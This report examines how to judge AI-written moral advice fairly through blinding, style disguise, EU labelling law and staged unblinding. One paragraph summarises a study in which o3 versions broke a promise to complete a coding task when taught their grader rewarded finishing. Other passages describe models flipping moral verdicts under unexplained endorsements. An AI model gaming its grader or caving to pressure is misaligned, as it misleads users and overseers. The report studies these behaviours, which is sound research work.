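Readers of moral advice recognised GPT-4's passages with 71% accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the style gave the passages away. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people recognised GPT-4's passages because they were better than the students'. Quality can also mislead readers, since Garcia and colleagues' readers often attributed AI answers to humans when they liked them.

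Researchers disagree about what to do with such guesses. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* warns that a late test can't distinguish failed blinding from a treatment that works, while a test straight after the procedure doesn't show whether the blinding lasted. It cites a review in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported any test of blinding. According to Lensen and colleagues, the CONSORT guidance no longer includes a request for such tests. *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* still recommends testing everyone meant to be blinded, and mentions the argument for testing earlier.

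*A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* proposes comparing treated and untreated people who made the same guess about their treatment. An organiser could similarly compare only the AI and human texts that readers took to be human. But if readers assume that humans wrote the texts they like, an AI text with a suspicious style would have to be especially likeable to be included, so the comparison would make the AI texts look better than they are.

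Readers who rate texts should guess who wrote them only after they have finished rating, because they learn from the question that AI may be involved. The first question should be an open one about who wrote the texts, as in Aharoni and colleagues' study, and a direct question about AI can follow. The answers show roughly what readers believed, but not why they believed it.

To find out whether style reveals the source, the organiser could ask a separate group to guess where each answer came from after reading only its first sentence or two, before the reasons appear. If they guess well, they are probably recognising the style. If they do no better than chance but readers of the whole answer do well, the cue comes later, perhaps in the reasons.

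### Disguising the style

The simplest remedy is to match the length of the human and AI answers. This removes one obvious cue but leaves vocabulary and tone, and it can change the quality of the answers. For example, a model might drop its second-best reason to halve its answer, or a person might add padding to double theirs. Aharoni and colleagues decided against an exact match because they wanted to test the kind of answer people normally get from GPT-4.

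Garcia and colleagues went further and had a model shorten another model's answers and add typing errors. Readers still agreed less with answers they believed were AI-written, but in the personal dilemmas their accuracy at identifying AI answers fell below 60%. At that accuracy, less than a fifth of the penalty would remain. Readers also stopped preferring the AI's answers in these dilemmas, but the rewriting may have removed reasons as well as polish, and applying it only to the AI's answers puts them at a disadvantage.

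A fairer method is to rewrite both sides in one plain style. If an AI does the rewriting, all the texts may sound like AI, but readers who dislike that will penalise both sides equally. However, the editor may change the content. A good editor, human or machine, tends to fill gaps in a muddled argument, and so improves the worse writer's answer more. Rewriting also removes tact and warmth, which matter if readers are judging whether the advice would help someone. To check the content, the organiser can ask the human writers whether the new version still gives their reasons, and can have other readers list the reasons in the original and rewritten versions of every answer.

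The most drastic remedy is to reduce each answer to numbered premises and a conclusion. Suppose a man asks whether to tell his dying mother that her dog has been run over, and someone replies, "I wouldn't. But if she asks you straight out, don't lie to her." An editor might reduce this to two premises (the news would hurt her, and she can do nothing about it) and a conclusion (he shouldn't tell her). The writer stated neither premise, so the editor has supplied the argument. The editor has also dropped the exception for a direct question, which may be the wisest part of the reply.

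This format works for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because tone is irrelevant to that. It works poorly for judging advice, where much of the skill lies in noticing what matters and how much. It also may not hide the source. Even after Garcia and colleagues evened out length and typing errors, readers took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of AI. An argument for sacrificing one person to save five has to mention both ideas, so an editor can't remove that cue.

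An organiser could also leave the texts unchanged and choose readers who rarely use AI, since they are the worst at recognising its writing. There are fewer such people every year, and they may want different things from moral advice than the people who would ask a chatbot for it.

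## When does the law require AI authorship to be disclosed?

An organiser who hides the source of AI-written texts has to check whether the law requires a label on them. In the European Union, this depends on who publishes the text, why, and whether a competent person has reviewed it. The rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024.

### Who has to disclose what

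The Act distinguishes providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that writes articles with it is a deployer. People who use AI only for personal purposes have none of a deployer's duties.

The current official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, contains five duties if its two rules on labels count separately.

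| Duty | Who bears it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Provider | It is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | The AI only does standard editing or changes little |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them from biometric data | Deployer | Some lawful policing |
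| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical works |
| Disclose AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review and editorial responsibility |

The other four duties also have exceptions for some uses that the law authorises against crime.

The first duty would apply to a chatbot that gives moral advice. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the chatbot's provider can skip the notice only if an average user would have almost no doubt that they were talking to an AI. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough. The duty covers only direct contact with an AI, so it doesn't apply when a helpline worker uses AI to help write a reply and sends it personally. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's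 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The second duty covers marks that software can read but people may not notice. A publisher can't rely on a hidden mark when the law requires a visible label, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains for deepfakes.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that text can't be a deepfake under the Act. An AI-generated recording of a bishop defending assisted dying would therefore come under the deepfake rule. An AI-written essay under the bishop's name would not, though it might still need a label under the separate rule for text.

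### An essay with and without an editor

Suppose a magazine posts a chatbot-written essay on its website arguing that people should be allowed to sell a kidney. Under the European Commission's definitions, the essay counts as published because a large and open-ended group of people can read it. It counts as informing the public because that definition covers opinions as well as facts. Organ sales are a matter of public interest, which includes public health. The magazine must therefore disclose that AI wrote the essay, unless it qualifies for the exemption.

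The exemption has two conditions. First, the essay must go through human review or editorial control. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Second, a person or organisation must be legally responsible for publishing the essay, and readers should be able to find out easily who that is.

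The table applies these conditions to the kidney essay. The results are inferences from the Commission's guidance, since no court ruling settles them.

| What the magazine does | Does the essay need a label? |
|---|---|
| Publishes it unread | Yes |
| Has an editor correct only the spelling | Yes |
| Has a second AI review it, then an editor check the grammar | Yes |
| Has an editor check the facts and argument, and takes responsibility | No |
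| Does the same, then has AI rewrite a section after approval | Yes |

The exemption depends on whether an editor has properly reviewed the text, regardless of how much of it AI wrote. Even a fully AI-written essay can appear without a label after such a review, but an unreviewed essay needs a label even if a person wrote it and AI then substantially altered it.

The standard for properly reviewing a moral argument is less clear. An editor can check how many patients die waiting for a kidney but can't confirm by fact-checking that selling one is morally acceptable. The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, and peer reviewers can approve a paper without agreeing with its conclusion. A medical ethicist would presumably be qualified to review the kidney essay, and an experienced opinion editor probably would be too.

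The rule doesn't cover some moral writing. A chatbot's private answer to one user isn't covered because it isn't published. An essay on whether a man should tell his dying mother about her dog may not concern a matter of public interest, though one on honesty in hospitals probably would. Someone who posts AI-written essays as a hobby has no duty to label them, but a blogger who regularly earns money from them counts as a professional.

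A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person wrote an essay. Because publishers can omit the label if someone with relevant knowledge checked the text, a label may even become a sign that nobody did. A reader who trusts a labelled essay less could then be responding reasonably to the lack of review, rather than showing prejudice against AI. The label will be weaker evidence that a text wasn't reviewed if many publishers also label reviewed texts voluntarily.

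Regulators may find it hard to tell whether anyone really reviewed a particular essay. Publishers following the EU's code of practice on AI content must name the person responsible and document their review procedures, but they don't have to record each review, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. News organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

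### What began in August and what began in December

All the duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to make their AI output detectable by software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, gave them the extra time.

A company whose chatbot was already on sale in July therefore had to start telling users in August that they were talking to an AI, but had until December to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated. A company that launched a chatbot in September had to do both immediately. Publishers got no extra time to label deepfakes or AI-generated text.

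For text, the date of publication matters more than the date of writing. Publishers don't have to label essays published before 2 August, but the European Commission says that an essay drafted by AI in July and published in August needs a label if no exemption applies. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

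### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which appeared on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the duties to mark and label content, while others have to show this in another way. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission, whose list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

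Providers that sign must normally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file, and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. A model can add one, for example, by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that software recognises.

The watermarking rule applies to plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 150 words of English. Most of GPT-4's moral judgments in Aharoni and colleagues' study would be too short to need a watermark, but a full reply in an advice column would usually be long enough.

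Watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts because the software has fewer words to test. The European Commission's Code therefore lets providers restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators. An ordinary member of a blind panel might not have access to it, but could still ask a chatbot, which doesn't need a watermark to recognise AI writing.

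The Code offers three optional EU icons for visible labels: one for content made entirely by AI, one for content modified by AI, and a basic version that lets readers open further details. Freshfields reports that in user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". Publishers can use their own label instead, but readers must be able to recognise it immediately, without clicking.

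The final version dropped an early draft's requirement that publishers classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", so they have some freedom in how they describe AI's role. The wording could matter, because readers in a study by Nahar and colleagues judged bad arguments less harshly when the label presented a human as the main author.

### China, California and scientific journals

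China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also combine visible labels with hidden ones in a file's metadata. They cover text as well as images and sound, and people who post AI-generated content online must declare it. Users can ask an AI service for content without the visible label, but they are then responsible for labelling it.

California's rules cover less writing. A law in force since July 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote. The state's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text. Under either law, a magazine could probably publish the kidney essay in California without a label.

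Scientific journals set their own conditions for publication. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommended that journals require authors to disclose their use of AI in both the cover letter and the manuscript. It also advised against listing a chatbot as a co-author, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the work. *Nature* banned AI authors in January 2023 and asked researchers to document their use of language models.

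Reviewers learn about the AI from a statement in the manuscript, even when the journal hides the authors' names. A double-blind journal could remove this cue by giving the statement only to the editor until the reviews are in.

### May a panel judge unlabelled texts?

Suppose a European university asks 200 people to judge moral arguments, half written by a commercial chatbot, without telling them which. Article 50 probably allows this, although it has no specific rule for blind panels. Under the European Commission's definitions, texts that only a closed group can read are not published, so the labelling rule for text doesn't apply. The panellists also read finished texts instead of exchanging messages with an AI, so nobody has to tell them they are dealing with one. Any watermark can stay in the text, where they won't see it.

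The organiser may want to remove metadata that names the AI system before sending out the files. Providers that sign the Code must prohibit users from deliberately removing such metadata, but the European Commission allows exceptions for legitimate purposes, including research.

Article 50 has no exception for readers who agree not to be told, so the study's lawfulness doesn't depend on the panellists' consent. If they talked to the AI directly, the organiser would need another exemption. The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who build a talking AI to test whether people can distinguish it from a human, and who don't have to reveal what it is. It is less clear whether this exclusion would cover an ordinary commercial chatbot, which wasn't developed solely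 for research.

The answer changes if the public can read the texts. A newspaper that prints two arguments about organ sales and asks readers to vote for the better one has published both. Unless an editor had reviewed the AI's argument and someone held responsibility for it, the newspaper would have to label it, which would spoil the blinding. If those conditions were met, the newspaper could wait until after the vote to reveal the author. A university that later put the winning AI essay on its public website would also have to label the essay or meet the same conditions.

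A lawful study could still conflict with the reasons for disclosure. The European Commission wants to prevent deception, fraud and large-scale manipulation, and to let people make informed choices and decide how far to trust what they read. The requirement for editorial responsibility also makes someone accountable for unlabelled text.

A panel can respect these aims if its members know that the organiser is withholding the authors' identities and will reveal them later. They can then refuse to take part, and nobody has misled them about what they are missing. The organiser can provide accountability by keeping a record of who or what wrote each text.

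However, telling readers beforehand that AI wrote some of the texts weakens the blinding. The organiser could instead tell them only that some information about the authors will come at the end, but someone who objects to reading AI-written moral advice might feel misled afterwards. An ethics committee would have to decide whether such general consent is enough, because the Act's research exclusion doesn't replace the ethical standards for research.

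## Would hiding the source help or hurt fair assessment of AI moral verdicts?

European law probably lets a panel judge AI moral arguments without labels, but whether that is a good idea depends on how people will use the verdict. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she may move her father into a care home, even though she promised him she never would. She can read its reasons and decide whether they persuade her, or she can take its word because she thinks it is usually right. Philosophers call the second option deference, and they disagree about whether adults should defer to anyone on moral questions.

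### Taking someone's word for what is right

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she objects to accepting a bare claim such as "it is wrong to eat animals" purely because a friend made it. But she thinks you may believe a friend who says that animals can suffer, and take moral advice if you assess it critically.

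Hills grants that you could gain knowledge this way, but thinks you usually wouldn't gain understanding. Someone who understands why a promise binds can explain it in their own words and work out what to do in a similar case. These skills take practice, like swimming. Hills also thinks understanding affects the worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

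*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people defer on moral questions all the time, and often should. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would gain if the answer were yes, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. If they kept reflecting after hearing the answer, they might talk themselves back into the one they wanted. A friend may also be better at spotting unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

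Hills and Sliwa disagree less in practice than this suggests. Hills accepts that people with biased or poor judgment may do better to defer, and Sliwa does not defend deference on controversial questions. She discusses Eleanor, who decides that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend says so. Other reliable friends disagree, so Eleanor would have reached the opposite conclusion if she had asked one of them instead.

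A person's choice of chatbot can determine the answer to a moral question in the same arbitrary way. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five recent models from different companies, and the models did not all give the same verdict on 21 of them. On questions like these, neither Hills nor Sliwa would want most people to simply adopt a chatbot's verdict.

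If the woman weighs the chatbot's reasons, she loses little by not knowing where they came from. The source is at most a clue, and it matters less the better she can check the argument. If she defers, she has only the source's record to go on, so a bare verdict from an unknown source is worth very little. For subjects in which AI outperforms experts, *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a middle course of adding the AI's output to your other evidence instead of letting it replace your judgment. You still need to know the AI's record to decide how much weight to give its output.

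### The case for hiding the source

Blinding readers to the source of a moral argument prevents two opposite reactions. Some readers dismiss the argument because a machine produced it. Others may accept it because the same machine writes excellent code, although success in one subject is weak evidence of success in another.

Hiding the source matters most when the conclusion is unwelcome. Suppose an essay argues that a family earning £60,000 a year should give away a tenth of it. A reader who knows a chatbot wrote the essay can dismiss it because a chatbot has no rent to pay. If a philosopher wrote it, the reader can ask whether the philosopher gives away a tenth. Neither response shows a flaw in the argument, and a reader who doesn't know the source has to look for a better objection.

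People may be more willing to hear disagreement than this example suggests. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots, tailored using a questionnaire about the person's values. One chatbot recommended the option those values favoured and gave reasons based on them. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. When asked which chatbot they would consult, people chose the third most often (40% of the time).

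The questionnaire may have misidentified the option some people preferred, so some of them may not have been seeking disagreement. But Park and colleagues also found that people were warier of handing over a decision than of asking for advice. When they considered new tasks, they rejected all three chatbots 12% of the time as advisers and 38% as agents that would act for them.

An organiser who uses AI judges has a further reason to hide who supports each answer. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine older models that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when the hint was right and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when it was wrong. On moral questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%.

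Kim and Flanigan show that an unexplained endorsement can change a model's moral verdict, which is reason enough to keep endorsements from an AI judge. They also conclude that the models can't tell good moral pressure from bad, but the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If those answers were unrelated to the benchmark's, we would expect the models to follow hints in both directions equally.

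### The case against

A human adviser's mistake affects the people who ask that adviser, but copies of one model can repeat a mistake to everyone. Suppose advisers are wrong about one dilemma in ten. If 10,000 people with the same dilemma each ask a different, independent adviser, about 1,000 of them get bad advice. If they all ask the same model, there is a one-in-ten chance that all 10,000 get bad advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this worry to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan on institutions that share an algorithm.

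Asking a second company's model helps less than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A blind reader who finds four essays in agreement may not realise that three came from one model. The organiser can prevent this by telling readers which texts share an author, without naming the author. But someone deciding whether a hospital or a school should rely on a model needs to know which model it is, to find out how many others already rely on it.

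A second worry is that a model may learn to please whoever rates its answers, since AI companies train models partly on those ratings. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

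The graders in this experiment were automated and the task was coding, so the results don't show that released models write moral essays to please human panels. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer. It had a small model argue about dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded the arguments that the model itself rated best. The model's ratings were a fair guide to human taste. When people strongly preferred one of two arguments and the model had a consistent preference, the model chose the same one 93% of the time.

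Training the model to write arguments that score well made it sound more confident but did not improve its moral judgment. It used "must" and "should" more, and the share of its everyday advice that was indirect or hedged fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story in about 45% of personal conflicts, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

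This is a serious objection to treating a blind panel's preference as proof of good judgment, but naming the source would not solve the problem. An AI label doesn't show readers which sentences lack substance, and in Nahar and colleagues' study it did not make them any better at spotting fallacies. An organiser can do more by planting flaws in some texts to see whether readers catch them, and by keeping the panel's scores out of the model's training.

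Developers can also have a financial interest in their models' moral verdicts. A company that sells chatbots to employers would profit if people came to believe that replacing staff with chatbots is morally fine, and readers of its model's essay on the subject deserve to know that. The organiser can disclose the interest without naming the company, for example by saying that the author's employer would gain if readers agreed. That description would fit a human lobbyist equally well, so it doesn't reveal that the author is an AI. If the essay is about AI itself, though, readers will probably guess that an AI wrote it.

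Another objection is that a model's verdict may depend on how someone words the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers repeated the same question. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. A model gave the same verdict under all three instruction formats in only 35.7% of cases.

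Newer models seem steadier. The five that Madur tested gave the same verdict to both versions of a reworded scenario in nine or ten cases out of ten. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), rewording medical cases changed the choices of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than 9% of the time, not clearly more often than asking the same question twice did. But neither study tested retelling whole stories from a different point of view, which had a much larger effect than small edits did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study.

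Instability matters much more to someone who defers than to someone who weighs reasons. If a chatbot gives the woman a good argument for moving her father, the argument is just as good even if the chatbot would have argued the opposite had she asked differently. She might ask for both arguments. But if she plans to defer to the chatbot, she needs to know how easily its answer changes, and she can't learn that from one blind verdict.

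Finally, no one is accountable for an unsigned verdict. If the woman follows bad advice, she can go back to the friend or complain about the professional who gave it, but she can do neither if the author is unknown. Sliwa describes a different failure of responsibility, in which a daughter asks her mother to make every hard moral decision and then blames her when one goes wrong. Naming the adviser would not make that daughter responsible, but it would give other people someone to question. An organiser who hides the author should therefore keep a record of who it was and take responsibility for the verdict while the name is hidden.

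Most of these objections apply to hiding the source permanently, or to deferring without a record. They are much weaker against hiding the source only until readers have judged the reasons.

### Judge first, then look

Forensic scientists developed a form of staged unblinding for DNA evidence. A sample from a crime scene may be damaged or contain DNA from several people, which leaves room for interpretation. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may see a match that isn't there. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter by Krane, Ford and colleagues, proposed that before seeing the suspect's profile, the analyst interpret the sample and write down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person.

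One critic, Jeffrey Wells, replied that nobody knew how often this bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody could tell whether the procedure would help. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed research, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to a bias found in so many other settings. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, pointed out that several of the studies Krane's group cited had tested students instead of trained examiners.

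The original proposal let analysts change their first interpretation freely as long as they documented the changes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) considered this too lax, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits revisions. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

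Dror and colleagues also suggest that examiners record how confident they are in each judgment before they see the suspect's sample. An examiner who was unsure at first can easily justify a change of mind. If an examiner was certain but later wants to change the judgment, a second examiner could review the change blind, or the laboratory could forbid it. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study of a mistaken fingerprint identification in which the examiner substantially changed the first analysis after seeing the suspect's print.

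A fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print because the task is to compare two prints, but someone who only wants to know whether a moral argument is good may never need the author's name. Staged unblinding is more useful when the panel judging the argument also has to advise people on how much to trust its author.

### One dilemma from start to finish

Suppose an organiser wants to assess a chatbot's answer to the woman with the promise. Her father now has dementia and left the gas on twice last month. She sleeps four hours a night. On his good days, he reminds her of her promise. The organiser adds a few irrelevant details, such as his old job on the buses, as Kilov and colleagues do in their harder scenarios.

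The organiser puts the question to the chatbot in 20 wordings. In 15 of them it answers that the woman may move her father, so the organiser uses one of those answers. Several hospital ethicists also write answers. The organiser chooses one by an ethicist who agrees with the chatbot and one by an ethicist who thinks the woman should keep her promise for now. The chatbot and the first ethicist reach the same conclusion, so readers who prefer the chatbot's answer to that ethicist's must do so for some other reason. The second ethicist's answer shows how readers treat a conclusion they may reject. An editor then makes the answers similar in length and style, and the ethicists check that their reasons are still intact.

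Readers give each answer up to five marks on each of Kilov and colleagues' five questions, for a total of 25. The questions ask whether the answer identifies the facts that matter, weighs them sensibly, explains why they matter, reaches a clear conclusion and notices missing information, such as whether a night carer would be enough. The organiser fixes the marking guide before reading any answers. Readers also rate, from 0 to 10, how far they would trust the author's verdict on a similar case without seeing any reasons. The marks measure the quality of the reasons, and the trust rating measures readers' willingness to defer.

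**The stages.** The organiser randomly divides 300 readers into three equal groups. All of them first write down their own verdict.

1. The staged group scores the answers blind, states its confidence in each score, and guesses who wrote each answer. It then sees each author's record and may revise its scores. Finally it learns who the authors are and may revise them again, giving a reason for every change.
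2. The repeat group scores the answers blind twice and never learns anything about the authors, which shows how much scores change on a second reading.
3. The open group sees the names and records from the start.

Putting the record before the name follows a later version of Dror's method. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that examiners start with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing information. Here the record is how often each author gave the same verdict when asked again in different words. The chatbot did so 75% of the time. The first ethicist reconsidered ten of her old cases and gave the same verdict in nine, or 90%. The organiser gives only the percentages, because readers who saw that one author had answered the same question 20 times would guess it was the chatbot.

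These invented averages show what the staged group might do with the two answers that agree.

| Rating | Blind | After the record | After the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reasons (out of 25) | 18.0 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Ethicist's reasons (out of 25) | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 10) | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Trust in the ethicist (out of 10) | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

Blind readers rated the chatbot's reasons 1.5 points higher. The records of its answers to other wordings barely changed those scores, which is right, because those answers don't show whether the chatbot took the gas seriously in this one. The records did lower trust in the chatbot by 1.4 points, which is sensible, because it changes its verdict a quarter of the time.

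Once readers saw the names, they scored the ethicist's reasons above the chatbot's, although the texts had not changed. If the repeat group's scores stayed about the same, and people in the staged group mention only who wrote the answers in their explanations, the shift is a label effect. The organiser should then use the blind scores to compare the arguments. The trust ratings made after readers saw the record are a better guide to how much to defer to each source. Trust fell slightly further after readers saw the name, but this drop is harder to interpret because they may reasonably worry that a chatbot gives thousands of other people the same answer.

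Other results would call for different conclusions.

| Result | What it probably means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Readers lower the chatbot's score after seeing the name and point to a flaw in the text | The name made them read more closely, or they went looking for an excuse | Ask new blind readers whether the flaw is real |
| The staged group changes nothing, but the open group scores the chatbot lower | Names matter, but people don't like to reverse a recorded score | Use the blind scores |
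| Neither group responds to the names | Any label effect is too small for this panel to detect | Use all the scores |
| Most readers guess which answer is the chatbot's | The blind scores may already include a reaction to AI | Rewrite the texts and try a new panel |
| Readers give low marks to whichever answer contradicts their own verdict | They are marking the conclusion instead of the reasons | Report the scores separately for readers on each side |

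The second row is a real possibility, since reviewers at the ITCS conference may have kept their scores for the same reason. The open group is there to show whether that has happened. One dilemma can't show how good the chatbot's moral reasoning is in general, so the organiser would have to repeat the whole test with many other dilemmas.

### Checks without an answer key

Even if the panel works perfectly and prefers the chatbot's argument, the woman still doesn't know whether she may move her father. Careful readers have found one case for moving him better than another, but both could be wrong. No version of the protocol can fix this, because there is no moral ground truth to compare the verdict with. An organiser can only look for signs that a verdict is mistaken.

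The factual premises are the easiest to check. If an answer assumes that people with dementia soon settle into a care home, someone can find out whether they do.

Another sign is a contradiction, such as a chatbot telling the woman that she may move her father and telling her brother, on the same facts, that she may not. But the absence of contradictions is weak evidence of good moral judgment, since a chatbot could be perfectly consistent by always telling people to keep their promises. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their trained model changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases when they reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3% before training, although its moral judgment had not improved. Showing the untrained model four arbitrary examples reduced the figure to 4.3%.

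The organiser can also test an author on cases that hardly anyone disputes. Sliwa imagines a man who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit. Nobody should take moral advice from an author who gets that wrong. But getting it right is little evidence of good judgment in harder cases. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 scenarios, but their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, partly because Madur had selected those cases for disagreement.

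The last check is whether readers keep their opinion after more thought. The organiser could return to the panel after six months, give everyone the best objections to their view, and introduce them to people who have cared for a parent with dementia. An opinion they still hold afterwards deserves more weight than one formed in a twenty-minute survey. But people can also use the time to find excuses for what suits them, as Sliwa warns, so the organiser should look separately at readers who face the same choice with their own parents. Reflection also may not produce agreement, since thoughtful people have disagreed for years about eating meat. If the panel is still divided about the promise, the organiser should tell the woman so and give her the objections that each side found hardest to answer.
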